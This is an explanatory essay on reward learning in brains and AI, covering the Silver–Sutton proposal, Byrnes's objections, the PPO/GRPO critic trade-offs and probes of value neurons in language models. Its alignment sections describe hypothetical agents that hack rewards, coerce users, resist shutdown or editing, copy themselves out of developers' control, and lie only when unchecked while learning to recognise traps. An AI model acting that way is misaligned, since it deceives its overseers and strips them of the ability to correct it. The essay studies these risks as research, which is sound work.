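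### A reward function that users can correct

In one such account, Silver and Sutton accept that an agent pursuing a single fixed signal would be hard to steer towards whatever its users want, so they propose a reward function that can itself learn.

The user begins by stating a broad goal, such as getting fitter. A neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world, picks out relevant measurements, and turns them into a single reward. In a simplified version, the reward might be

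r = w₁ × (heart-rate score) + w₂ × (hours of sleep) + w₃ × (steps taken)

where the weights w set how much each measurement counts. The agent then learns, largely on its own, to act in ways that make r high. From time to time the user reports how satisfied they are, and the system uses those reports to adjust the weights. Say that w₃ starts out too high and the agent keeps urging the user to go for walks at midnight. The user complains, the system moves weight from steps to sleep, and the agent learns again under the new reward.

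Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. The lower level changes the agent's behaviour to increase the reward, and the upper level changes the reward function to improve the user's feedback. Because most of the learning happens at the lower level, a small amount of human feedback can guide what the agent learns from a large amount of experience.

They think an adjustable reward function could make agents safer in one respect than a fixed goal would. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth to do so. They suggest that signs of human concern would change an adjustable reward long before that, much as people set goals for each other and revise them when they notice someone gaming the system. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" between what an AI pursues and what people want from it. They also acknowledge that agents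 acting alone over long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which think less like humans may be harder to understand. Silver said on DeepMind's podcast that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

### Byrnes's objection

Like them, Steven Byrnes expects the most powerful future AI to be reinforcement learning agents. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, from April 2025, he argues that their safety proposal would fail.

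Part of Byrnes's objection is that an agent could raise the measurements in ways the user did not intend. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on a Spanish exam, the agent could bribe or threaten the examiner. Letting the user adjust the weights does not help, he argues, if every available setting rewards something that a capable enough agent could get by harmful means. He compares the range of possible reward functions to a "100-dimensional snake pit". If the agent's ultimate goal is to get good feedback from the user, it could pressure the user into giving it. Byrnes supports this with examples and a challenge to write down a reward function he cannot break. These do not prove that every setting is dangerous, but Silver and Sutton have not described a safe one.

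Engineers already fix such problems through what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train the agent and watch what it does. When it does something they did not intend, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. In a boat-racing game, for instance, an agent learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. A designer could respond by rewarding progress along the course.

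His central claim is that this loop eventually stops working because the agent gets better at planning. A person who expects the cafeteria to be closed will pack a lunch. Likewise, an agent that can foresee that being switched off or edited would hurt its aims will plan around it. It might behave well for as long as anyone is watching, or copy itself to computers its developers do not control. Developers cannot correct an escaped copy by changing the reward function later. Earlier warning signs might not help much either, since engineers would probably train away the visible misbehaviour and believe they had solved the problem.

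Designers could reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour, which would give the agent less reason to seize control of anything. Byrnes thinks this would help but would sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton most want.

The objection applies most strongly to agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reward. An agent trained like AlphaProof, first on human examples and then on its own experience, might keep some of the kindness that Byrnes thinks language models take from human writing. It is unclear how much would remain if the agent learned from a thousand times as much experience as human data, and Silver and Sutton aim to make the human share smaller.

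### Replies to the objection

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested a possible "smart Silver-sympathetic response". A defender of Silver could concede that the sketch is not a full solution and that the brain's reward circuits are worth studying, but argue that researchers will have time to improve their methods before any AI can do large-scale, irreversible damage. On this view, alignment is an ordinary engineering problem, and Silver can reasonably spend most of his effort on making agents capable.

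This is probably the best defence available, because it accepts Byrnes's account of how debugging fails and disputes only when it fails. It works only if agents reveal their faults while people can still correct them, and if the corrections fix the causes. The commenter gave no evidence that agents will reveal their faults in time, but Byrnes has not shown that they must reveal them too late. Byrnes replied that the first question is whether the problem has a workable solution at all, and if it has none, more time will not help.

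Another commenter argued that reward hacking, or earning high reward in ways the designer did not intend, would also limit what AI systems can do. If developers rewarded AI systems for writing impressive AI research papers, the systems might learn to write papers that look good but contain nothing that works. Progress would then stall until someone found a real solution, which might also help with safety. Byrnes replied that developers could delay the reward until they knew the results. An agent told to earn a billion dollars could get its reward a year later, after the money had reached the bank and someone had checked how the agent got it. An agent that could learn from such rare rewards could be very useful and profitable without caring about anyone, at least until it could take control of the reward. He does not think delaying the reward would work for alignment research, because people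 in that field disagree for years about which arguments are sound, and an agent could earn its reward by being persuasive.

Another reply is that an agent might learn early in training that coercion is bad, because it is too weak to coerce anyone and clumsy attempts would bring bad feedback, and then keep to that later. Byrnes answers that a strong learner finds the exceptions, just as a chess program that has learned not to lose its queen can still discover a good queen sacrifice. This comparison depends on the agent continuing to revise what it values as new rewards arrive, as a chess program does in training. The same commenter expected a sufficiently coherent agent to prevent further changes to its aims at some point, which would make what it learned while it was weak matter a great deal.

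## The view that artificial agents need not learn as brains do

Sutton wants machines to learn from reward, but the case for ignoring how brains do it also draws on one of his essays. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Each time, building in knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from more search and learning.

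The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, writing in the magazine Asterisk, describes how this changed AI researchers' attitude to the brain. DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program drew on dopamine research and on the way brains replay memories. By around 2020, many AI researchers had accepted Sutton's lesson, and language models were improving quickly with the transformer, a network design that draws little on the brain.

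The essay supports this attitude less than it may seem to. Sutton objects to building in things like hand-written knowledge of phonemes or chess positions, and researchers' beliefs about how their own minds work. He wants programmers to build in only the methods that discover such things, and a learning rule is one of those methods. He counts learning a value function through self-play among the reasons for success in Go. So the lesson doesn't settle which learning rule works best, and the answer may depend on whether the learner is made of cells or silicon.

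### What a synapse can detect and a computer can calculate

Networks learn by changing the strength of their connections, which are synapses in a brain and weights in a program. After a mistake, something has to determine which connections to change. Suppose a synapse excites cell A, and A affects the network's output by two routes, one that raises it by 3 and one that lowers it by 2. Strengthening the synapse then raises the output. If the second route lowered the output by 5, strengthening the synapse would lower it. The synapse has no information about this difference, which lies in connections elsewhere, because it can respond only to the two cells it joins and the chemicals that reach it.

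A broadcast signal such as dopamine is one way around this problem. But every recently active connection receives the same signal, so a connection that did harm may grow stronger along with those that helped, and such mistakes take many trials to average out.

A computer has access to every weight, so it can use backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. These figures, together called the gradient, allow each weight to be adjusted separately. On this argument, the dopamine broadcast solves a problem that computers do not have. The contrast may be less sharp, though, because neuroscientists still disagree about whether brains approximate gradients in some other way.

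Exact gradients do not make reward errors unnecessary, however. A computer can calculate a gradient only through operations whose formulas it knows. If a program writes a proof and a mathematician rejects it, no formula connects the rejection to each weight. What the program can calculate is how each weight affected the probability of writing that proof. Reinforcement learning combines this with a judgment of the outcome:

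change in a weight = learning rate × (outcome − baseline) × effect of that weight on the log-probability of the answer

The bracket is a single number that applies to the whole network, much like a dopamine signal. Its baseline has a more limited role than the prediction in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, as Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*. Subtracting the same baseline whatever the answer only reduces the noise in learning. It leaves the average direction of learning unchanged because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so raising them all equally has no effect on average. If rewards are always 10 or 11, a learner without a baseline strongly reinforces every answer it tries, while one with a baseline of 10.5 reinforces the better answers and discourages the others.

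The ideal baseline is close to the value function, which a critic trained by TD learning can estimate. Developers of language models started with critics but later largely stopped using them.

### How language models are trained

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. The text supplies the correct token at every position. Pretraining involves prediction errors, but they are errors about the next token, not about reward.

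Developers then train the model to give answers that people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. (It can also teach the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a form of reward hacking.) Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, recount that early systems mostly did this with an algorithm called PPO, short for Proximal Policy Optimization. PPO has a critic and judges each token by a sum of TD errors:

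advantage = δ(now) + γλ·δ(next) + (γλ)²·δ(the one after) + …

Here δ is the TD error from the earlier worked example, and λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much the learner relies on the critic. At λ = 0, the learner uses only the current TD error. At λ = 1, the critic's later estimates cancel out, leaving the actual outcome minus the critic's estimate at that token.

Even with a critic, such training may involve little moment-by-moment learning of value. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, studied a common arrangement in which reward comes only at the end and the critic's target at every token is the final result. If an answer turns out wrong, the target is 0 throughout, including at points where the model was on course to succeed. To estimate the true values, they had the model complete the same partial answer many times and counted the successes.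 The success rate often jumped or fell sharply within an answer, while the critic's estimates stayed nearly flat. Part of the reason lies in the critic's average squared error, which splits into two terms:

(average estimate − outcome)² + variance of the estimates within the answer

The second term penalises the critic whenever its estimate changes during an answer. When Li and colleagues trained the critic at only three well-spaced points in each answer, its error fell by between 11% and 36%, depending on how far through the answer they measured it.

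Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses neither a critic nor a separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers that someone has already ranked and adjusts the language model to favour the better answer more strongly than a frozen copy of the original model does. The model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it doesn't have to write new answers during training. This may make DPO less effective. In a related experiment in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, training a model on its own correct answers worked significantly better when the answers came from the current version of the model than from an earlier one. Trial and error can evidently help even a learner with no value function.

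*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps trial and error but drops the critic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the critic is typically as large as the model it helps to train, so dropping it saves a lot of memory. By 2026, according to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), reinforcement learning for reasoning had converged on methods like this, which take the baseline from several answers to the same question.

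### Eight answers to one question

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths question, and a checker gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. Two are correct, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. A correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. Training then makes every token in the two correct answers more likely and every token in the other six less likely.

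The same calculation for other results gives these figures:

| Correct answers out of eight | Mean reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to score |

As with the monkeys' juice, a success has the most effect when it is rare and none when it is certain. A variant of GRPO skips the division, so when two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. These values equal the Rescorla-Wagner errors for a cue that predicts a reward of 0.25.

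GRPO drops any estimate of value that changes as the answer unfolds. Suppose a wrong answer contains nine sound steps and then a slip. A TD learner with an accurate critic would register a negative error at the slip. GRPO gives −0.58 to the whole answer, so it discourages the nine good steps as well. GRPO also doesn't learn its baseline. It computes the average afresh for each question and then discards it, whereas an animal's prediction carries over from one trial to the next. GRPO can do this because a computer can return to exactly the same starting point eight times.

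DeepSeek's own results suggest that the lost detail was useful, since a version of GRPO that scored each step of the reasoning did better than one that scored only the final answer. But crude feedback can still produce large gains. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters that initially scored 80.4% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, using a Python tool. Training with a stabilised version of GRPO, without a critic, raised its score to 93.5%.

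Pretraining may explain why so little feedback is enough. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model's most frequent answer, but not the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. Training seemed mostly to make the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. This was a small model from early 2024, so the same may not hold for later systems. The result is consistent with *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), which observes that simple methods work unexpectedly well in language models, but that group averages generally cannot replace a critic in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent starts without pretraining.

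### When a critic is worth its cost

Dropping the critic trades one kind of error for another. A critic can be wrong in a consistent direction, and collecting more attempts doesn't cure that. Without a critic, each update depends more on luck, but luck averages out over a large batch of attempts. Wei and colleagues express the trade-off in an approximate formula for how closely an update based on B attempts points in the best direction:

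closeness ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c measures how well the method's average update lines up with the true gradient, where 1 is perfect alignment, and ν (nu) measures the update's noise. In an invented example, a method with a critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and a method without one has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 attempts per update, the method with a critic scores 0.57 and the other scores 0.30. With 10,000 attempts, they score 0.80 and 0.95. The two methods score the same at 1,500 attempts.

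Their experiments mostly followed this pattern. Across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, PPO generally led with small batches and GRPO caught up as batches grew. On maths questions, GRPO matched a version of PPO that relied lightly on its critic once each update used 256 answers. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, it needed 2,048 attempts. When a simulated running robot had to take 200 actions in a row, that version of PPO still led even with 65,536 attempts per update. In five-action tasks, GRPO was ahead with 16 attempts or fewer. The evidence from language models is less secure than that from simulated robots, because each terminal setting had only one training run and the critics could see information hidden from the model they were helping to train, which may have inflated PPO's results.

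These results suggest one reason why different methods might suit brains and data centres. An animal cannot live through the same moment thousands of times and average the results. When attempts are few and long, a learned prediction is useful even if it is somewhat inaccurate, but a company that can run thousands of attempts needs it less. If that is right, the dopamine match is informative about agents that have to learn from scarce experience, but much less so about agents in general.

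Some language models now learn in a situation closer to the animal's, because developers train them to carry out long tasks with tools. Hou and colleagues point out that a group of attempts can't be used until the slowest has finished, and that a real environment often allows only one. Their method therefore uses one attempt per task and brings back a critic. It calculates a TD error from the end of one action to the start of the next, skipping the text that the environment sends back. Developers used the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, so TD errors still play a part in training some large models.

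The critic accounts for only part of that method's success. On a set of olympiad problems, plain GRPO reached 55.8% before its training collapsed. GRPO reached 70.0% with an added rule that ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them. The full method, which includes the critic, reached 74.0%.

Other groups have found a similar division of labour, with exceptions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, built a lighter version of Hou and colleagues' method, which beat GRPO on tasks with many turns but lost to it on single-turn reasoning. But Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model stably for 1,450 updates with one attempt per question and no critic, using the average over a batch of different questions as the baseline. Critics are also hard to build well at this scale. *Bringing Value Models Back*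 (2026) reports that the errors of conventional critics do not reliably shrink as the models get bigger.

### Value signals inside language models

A model can develop something like a critic even if its developer leaves the critic out of the training program. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, a model they describe as trained only to predict the next token. They gave it a simple game in which a first choice led to one of two states and a second choice brought a reward. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. It often found the best strategy over 30 rounds, and a TD learner that counted future reward fitted its choices better than one that counted only immediate reward.

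Demircan and colleagues then used a second network to break the model's internal activity down into simpler features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error, so it tracked about a third of the variation. When they switched it off, the model played significantly worse and behaved less like a TD learner. They also found TD-like signals when the model followed a random walk through a network of names, a task with no reward, so some of these signals may be part of a more general ability to predict what comes next.

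Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, named two groups of units "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". To find the value neurons, they trained a small network, or probe, to predict from the activity in one layer of a language model whether the model would answer correctly. The probe predicted about as well after they removed its least important inputs and kept fewer than 1% of the total. Silencing the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer, by setting them to zero, cut a 7-billion-parameter model's score on maths problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried. Silencing the same number of random neurons left the score at 74.6%. Silencing the value neurons made little difference to recall of facts in the one layer where they tested it.

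For the dopamine neurons, the model's chance of success at the end of each paragraph was estimated by having it complete the answer several times. The change in this estimate from one paragraph to the next served as the temporal-difference error, and a second probe was trained to predict it. One neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical error. When the probe chose among four candidate next steps, accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice.

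Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons overlap with units whose activity is unusually large, and silencing those units might disrupt reasoning for reasons unrelated to value. The value neurons were also only modestly better than chance at predicting whether an answer would be correct. They scored 0.67 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the length of the question alone scored 0.62.

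Calling units in the language model "dopamine neurons" also implies more than the experiments show. When Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine cells, the rats learned something they would otherwise have missed. The model's units carry information about progress, but nobody has shown that they change any weights.

But engineers can use such information in training. Choi and colleagues trained a simple linear probe to read a model's expected reward from its internal activity, and used the result as the baseline. A baseline that depends on the answer being scored would distort learning, so they had the model answer each question twice and took each answer's baseline from the other. On maths problems this scored 50.1%, against 49.3% for PPO with a separate full-sized critic. The gap is small, but it suggests that much of what a critic has to learn may already be in the model. The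 probe gives only one estimate per question, so it doesn't restore moment-by-moment learning of value.

### The comparison with human learners

The main objection to the engineering view is that people keep learning throughout their lives and seem to need far less experience than artificial agents do. Marblestone writes that no current AI can learn fully continuously, because a system's knowledge is fixed once its training ends. Driving is a popular example of the difference in experience. Many people learn with a few dozen hours of practice, while companies have spent years and billions of dollars on driverless cars.

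One reply is that counting only those few dozen hours leaves out most of what helps the driver learn. Evolution shaped the human visual system and the ability to control movement. The learner has also spent more than a decade moving around, watching traffic and riding in cars. And engineers have spent over a century redesigning roads, signs and vehicles to suit human eyes and hands. The brain's learning rule, however good, can't make up for the loss of some of these advantages. A blind person, for example, can't safely learn to drive on today's roads.

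The reply is persuasive about driving, and it makes pretraining look less like an unfair advantage. A fair comparison would set a language model's pretraining against evolution and childhood together. But evolution did not supply experience the way a collection of text does, because whatever it passes on has to fit in the genome. The genome has about three billion letters and would take up less than a gigabyte on a computer. That is far too little to store a record of ancestral lives, though it could specify a good starting structure, useful innate rewards and an efficient learning rule. So even allowing for what people start with, part of their advantage may come from how they learn.

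None of this shows that dopamine is the source of the advantage, because a new driver also benefits from planning ahead and from being told what to do. To measure how much the error signal contributes, researchers would need to compare learners that differ in little else. Wei and colleagues' experiments come closest to this, and in them a critic was better mainly when attempts were few or long.

Marblestone reports that many AI researchers think machines do not need to learn continually, because a large enough model might already know enough. Models can also learn new things from their prompts, as Llama did in the game, but this leaves no lasting change in the weights. An agent whose weights keep changing while it works will often face a situation only once, so it will have no group of eight attempts to average for a baseline. A critic trained on TD errors could provide the baseline instead,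 as could Hu and colleagues' average over other tasks or a readout of the model's own activity like the one Choi and colleagues built.

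## The view that the brain's reward function matters more than its error signal

Every method compared so far, from TD learning to GRPO, takes reward as given. Adam Marblestone and Steven Byrnes think the brain is most useful as a guide to what should be rewarded. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored the training signals that determine what a network learns to do. If he is right, the dopamine error signal belongs to a problem that engineers have mostly solved, and the innate circuits that generate reward are what make people care about each other.

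Marblestone proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals for different parts of the cortex. Byrnes has since developed a detailed theory of how such signals might produce social feelings, and his revised *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* makes the design of reward functions a priority for safety research.

### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts their outcomes. At birth it can do little of this, much like an artificial network whose weights are still random. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows mostly innate rules. It produces the reflexes a newborn needs and sends the rewards and other signals that train the learning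 subsystem.

Evolution could not simply make survival or reproduction the reward, because the signal would come too late for an animal to learn from it. Marblestone argues that evolution built in many intermediate rewards, for things like food, warmth, play, exploration and company. These rewards differ between species. A young beaver may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, and a young squirrel may be drawn to acorns. Silver and colleagues used the example of a squirrel to argue that almost any reward could produce intelligence. Marblestone points out that squirrels and people have learning subsystems with much the same structure, yet squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other.

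The steering subsystem has its own crude sensory processing. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, reacts to movement, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Such detectors respond to simple shapes and motions, so one that evolved to detect venomous spiders might fire at a harmless centipede and miss a venomous spider that is sitting still.

No such detector could pick out a respected scientist. The cortex learns that concept during a person's life, so the genome cannot specify in advance which cells will represent it. Yet a scientist's opinion can make someone feel proud or ashamed. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, used the term "symbol grounding" for the general puzzle of how abstract symbols connect to things in the world. Byrnes's theory is mainly an attempt to solve this puzzle for social feelings.

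### From an admired colleague to a pang of shame

His solution depends on "thought assessors", small learned circuits that he expects to find mostly in the striatum and amygdala. Each receives activity from the learning subsystem and predicts one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps, tears or flight. One of them predicts how good or bad a thought is overall, much as a critic does. Marblestone says there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors.

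A thought assessor learns from the difference between the reaction that occurs and the one it predicted. For example, an invented assessor for fear has two inputs, "spider" and "garage". Both start with a weight of 0, the prediction is the sum of the weights of the active inputs, and each active input's weight changes by half the error. The first time a spider startles someone in the garage, the prediction is 0 and the reaction is 1, so both weights rise to 0.5. On the next visit there is no spider and no fear, so the weight of "garage" falls to 0.25. After two more pairs of visits like these, "spider" has a weight of about 0.72 and "garage" about 0.14. This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a fear reaction in place of reward. If a friend now says there is a spider on the person's back, the word alone activates "spider", and the assessor's high output can set off the reaction.

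Marblestone illustrates social feelings with the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a circuit that could produce shame in such a situation.

The circuit starts with innate detectors for faces, voices and eye contact. When one of them fires, it switches on a signal in the steering subsystem. Byrnes calls this signal the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species). An assessor learns which patterns in the cortex usually accompany the flag. After that, just thinking about the colleague can switch the flag on.

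The steering subsystem also needs a signal for how the colleague feels. Throughout a person's life, another assessor learns to connect the cortex's pattern for feeling displeased with the person's own displeasure. Byrnes suggests that when the flag comes on, for a fraction of a second the person stops attending to their own body and the cortex settles on whatever feeling best fits the colleague's frown. The assessor responds to that pattern as usual, but because the flag is on, the steering subsystem treats the result as the colleague's displeasure. Byrnes adds that this need not involve empathy in the everyday sense, since a learned association between the colleague and a feeling is enough.

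Bodily arousal then sets how much the colleague's displeasure matters. Arousal is higher when an encounter feels high-stakes, and people learn from experience whose opinion can affect their lives. Byrnes used to think that we want approval from people in proportion to how much we admire them, but he now thinks the stakes matter more. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

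In simplified form, the circuit calculates

reward = (+1 for a friend, −1 for an enemy) × stakes × how pleased the other person seems

In an example with invented numbers, the colleague counts as a friend, the stakes are 0.9 and the colleague's apparent pleasure is −0.8, so the reward is 0.9 × −0.8 = −0.72. If a stranger frowned the same way and the stakes were 0.1, the reward would be only −0.08.

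This explains why the colleague's unhappiness feels bad, but not why you feel shame, which is about what the colleague thinks of you. Byrnes proposes that the circuit responds most strongly when someone looks straight at you or calls your name, which is usually when they are thinking about you. The learning subsystem therefore comes to associate the bad feeling with being disliked as well as with other people being unhappy. If he is right, a single circuit produces both compassion and the wish for admiration.

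### Rewards from sights and rewards from thoughts

Once thought assessors exist, a thought can trigger a reward on its own. Someone who realises an hour after a conversation that a confusing remark was a compliment feels pleased, although nothing around them has changed. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses spiders to explain why this affects what a learner comes to value.

A big spider nearby is bad for an animal whether or not the animal can see it. The genome can build a detector for a visible spider but not for a hidden one. Suppose someone has learned a value of −0.8 for seeing a spider. Because the situations are similar, they at first give the same value to knowing that a spider is behind them. But if only the sight of a spider triggers negative reward, the hidden spider brings a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, and as long as the spider doesn't bite, their estimate for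 the hidden spider goes from −0.8 to −0.4, then −0.2, then −0.1, so they learn to treat shutting their eyes as a way to deal with a spider.

Now suppose that the thought of a spider triggers its own negative reward, say −0.72. The estimate for the hidden spider goes from −0.8 to −0.76, then −0.74, and stays negative. The resemblance between the two situations now affects the reward itself, so each experience confirms the negative estimate. In the first case, the resemblance affected only the value function, and later errors erased its effect.

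The assessor must not unlearn its response, though. If it kept learning while the spider was hidden, it would learn that the thought of spiders predicts nothing. Byrnes proposes that the assessor learns only while the person is attending to what they see, and responds the rest of the time without learning. He adds that the sight of a spider forces the person to attend to it. Otherwise, a person daydreaming about a singer when the spider appeared might learn to fear the singer.

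The same arrangement could explain why people keep caring about a friend who has moved abroad. They learn to care about others by being around them, and that concern does not fade merely because someone is absent.

In Byrnes's theory, much of the reward function is itself learned, through prediction errors and a rule about when learning should stop. He suspects that the signals that train thought assessors arrive as dopamine. An engineer who wanted to copy this reward function would therefore also have to copy part of the brain's learning machinery, which complicates the claim that reward matters more than learning rules.

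Byrnes and the researcher Beren Millidge disagree about whether empathy needs a special mechanism. Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally from learning to predict reward. Another person's pain resembles one's own, so a learner that gives a bad value to its own pain will also give a bad value to other people's. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things. Tofu looks like feta, yet people can love one and dislike the other. By the logic of the spider example, a learner that felt nothing when others were hurt would soon stop treating their pain as its own. If Millidge is right, machines might acquire some empathy without a reward designed for it, but they would have to keep treating the two kinds of pain as similar despite all the experience that shows how they differ.

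### Why punishing lies may teach concealment

Rewards triggered by thoughts are rare in AI. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. The name comes from the school of psychology that dismissed talk of thoughts and feelings. The score in a video game is behaviourist, and so is the reward model in RLHF, because it scores only the text the language model produces. A reward for curiosity is not behaviourist, because it depends on how well the agent could already predict what it observes. Byrnes thinks human social drives are not behaviourist either.

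*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable agent trained on behaviourist rewards would end up cooperating only when it could not safely do otherwise. Overseers can punish only the lies they detect, so in practice they penalise getting caught.

Suppose that an AI gains 1 from a successful lie and loses 5 when its overseers catch it, and that they can check nine answers in ten. These invented figures give the following results:

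| Behaviour | Average reward per answer |
|---|---|
| Never lies | 0 |
| Lies every time | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4 |
| Lies only when nobody can check | 0.1 × 1 = +0.1 |

Training would quickly discourage indiscriminate lying. But if the AI can tell which answers nobody can check, the reward favours lying there. Better checking reduces the advantage of lying but doesn't remove it. Byrnes expects capable learners to find this exception, just as game-playing programs learn that Pac-Man should avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue.

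Developers could set traps, offering the AI fake opportunities to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes thinks this would teach it to recognise traps. He compares the AI to a prisoner who has been caught and punished several times but still wants to leave, and would walk out if a riot left the gates open. The comparison is inexact, because the prisoner wanted his freedom before anyone punished him, whereas training would shape the AI's wants from the beginning. Byrnes's other comparison avoids this problem. Someone who buys a bad scone still likes good scones but chooses them more carefully. Similarly, an AI that had already profited from undetected lies might respond to a trap by becoming more careful about when it lies, while still wanting what lying gets it.

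A commenter on the post objected that overseers need only be good enough that the AI can't systematically exploit their mistakes, and that other AI systems could help them. The commenter added that training rewards actions over a limited period, so it would not reinforce a grab for power that paid off much later. Byrnes conceded that AI assistants might stop an AI in training from sliding far towards serious misconduct, but he maintained that the AI would still want to escape if it were certain of success. He answered the point about the limited period by saying that his ten-year-old son is following a 30-year career plan. This example shows that a learner can plan far beyond the period its rewards have covered, but not that training would give an AI a wish to escape. The commenter suggested that Byrnes should say "this might happen", which seems fairer than Byrnes's view that such reward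 functions are doomed.

A reward that depends on thoughts could, in principle, penalize lying even when the lie goes undetected. Someone who deceives a friend still knows what they have done, and imagining the friend's hurt or contempt may trigger a negative reward. But Byrnes admits that his post does not explain in any detail how his pessimistic argument would fail for such reward functions. He also thinks that rewarding curiosity makes an AI harder to align, so whether basing reward on internal states makes an AI safer depends on which states are rewarded.

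### Evidence from birds, mice and flies

Songbirds provide the best biological example of the brain computing a reward in a complicated way. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song, then practises it thousands of times. Marblestone reports that dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so the performance stays as it is.

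In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, Byrnes argues that a bird learning to sing needs more than one reward signal. The part of its brain that controls the notes should receive more reward when the song sounds better. But the bird also has to choose between practising and looking for food, and practice matters most when it sings badly. If good singing were the only source of reward, a poor singer would have little reason to practise. He cites a 2011 paper by Fee and Goldberg as evidence that birds solve this by sending different signals to different brain areas.

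The songbird example shows that a learned memory can help determine reward and that social context can change the calculation. But the bird is listening to notes it has sung, so its dopamine response does not show that a thought alone can trigger a reward. Byrnes's explanation of concern for absent people requires thoughts to have this effect.

Fruit flies offer evidence that a brain can use many training signals at once. According to Marblestone, a fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations. This arrangement would suit a set of assessors that each learn to predict something different. But 20 kinds of neuron in a fly are weak evidence for hundreds or thousands of assessors in a person, and separate signals could equally serve simpler kinds of learning.

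A 2023 study of mice by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone takes this as support for the theory, because a large set of innate rules requires many specialised parts, while a general learning system can repeat one basic design. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, so they might need a wide variety of cells even if they played no part in training the rest of the brain.

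Other experiments on mice link the hypothalamus more directly to social motives. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits through which isolation produces an unpleasant state, something like loneliness, that drives a mouse to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a circuit that controls mating by combining the animal's internal drive with social contact. Neither result explains how a concept learned in the cortex could activate such a circuit, and studies of helping don't explain it either. Rats free trapped companions they are friendly with, but Byrnes acknowledges that the sound of a happy squeak might be rewarding in itself, in which case his circuit isn't needed to explain the behavior.

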